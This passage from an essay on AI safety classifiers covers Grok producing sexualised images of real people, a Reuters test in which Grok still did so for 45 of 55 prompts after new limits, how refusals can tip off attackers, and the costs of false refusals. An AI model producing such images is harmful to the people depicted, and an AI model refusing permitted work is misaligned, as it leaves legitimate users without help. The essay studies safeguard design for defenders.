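The cause is harder to identify. Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9 (Nolan, 2026). On January 14, xAI announced a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). AI Forensics was already recording the lower share by then. The paywall, unannounced changes to the filters and the public outcry could all have contributed.

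Some of the misuse may also have moved to Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics found could still produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X. The group didn't track whether users moved there, so the fall on X may overstate the fall in harm.

Malwarebytes (2026) describes a Reuters experiment, run after X announced the new limits, in which Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. This result is compatible with a real fall in such images on X, because a safeguard can deter casual users, who make up most of the traffic, and still fail against determined ones. Such a safeguard helps a good deal with a harm that many casual users cause, but very little with one that a single determined person could cause.

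### What a block gives away

A defender can treat a refusal as a sign that the submitted material has a problem worth investigating, and an attacker could do the same. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, describes this as an opportunity for defenders.

A block from a more selective classifier gives more information about whether an item is dangerous. Suppose 1% of submitted items contain something dangerous, and a classifier blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. A blocked item then has about a 48% chance of being dangerous. If the classifier instead blocked half of the harmless items, that chance would be only 1.8%.

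Reducing false alarms can therefore make each block more informative to an attacker. This is rarely a good reason to keep a bad classifier, since false refusals affect everybody. But if a refusal gives the attacker something useful, the provider should count the block as only a partial success.

### When to add the layer

A new layer is most likely to reduce net harm when it covers severe harms, catches requests that the existing layers miss, and restricts access to a capability that other models lack. It also helps if verified professionals can get access another way.

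A layer can perform well in tests and still prevent almost no harm. The July classifier on Fable 5 stopped nearly every use of a technique, but Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the technique's results. If 99% of blocked users could get equivalent help elsewhere, a layer like the one in the example, which catches one request a day, would reduce net harm only if the expected harm of each request it caught exceeded $500,000.

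A layer can also add nothing because it overlaps with existing layers, but this can mislead a provider that is deciding what to remove. Suppose two identical classifiers catch the same 900 harmful requests, which no other layer catches. Removing either one is safe because the other still catches them, but removing both would let all 900 through. The provider has to retest what each remaining layer adds after every change to the stack.

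An added layer does net harm if it makes reviewers miss more problems than it newly catches, or if the people it wrongly refuses would have prevented more harm than it stops. In either case, the layer is still harmful when the stakes are higher.

A provider can estimate *N* and *F* before the new layer blocks anyone by running it silently on requests that the current stack lets through and having people check a sample of the flags. It probably can't estimate *H* well, but it can calculate how large *H* would have to be for the layer to reduce net harm and judge whether that is believable. It should run the same calculation for improving an existing classifier, which might stop the same requests with fewer false refusals.

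Whether another layer reduces net harm will also change as other models improve. A provider that adds a cybersecurity layer to a new model should review it after about six months, because current estimates of how far open models lag behind new ones imply that they may by then be able to do much of what the layer blocks.
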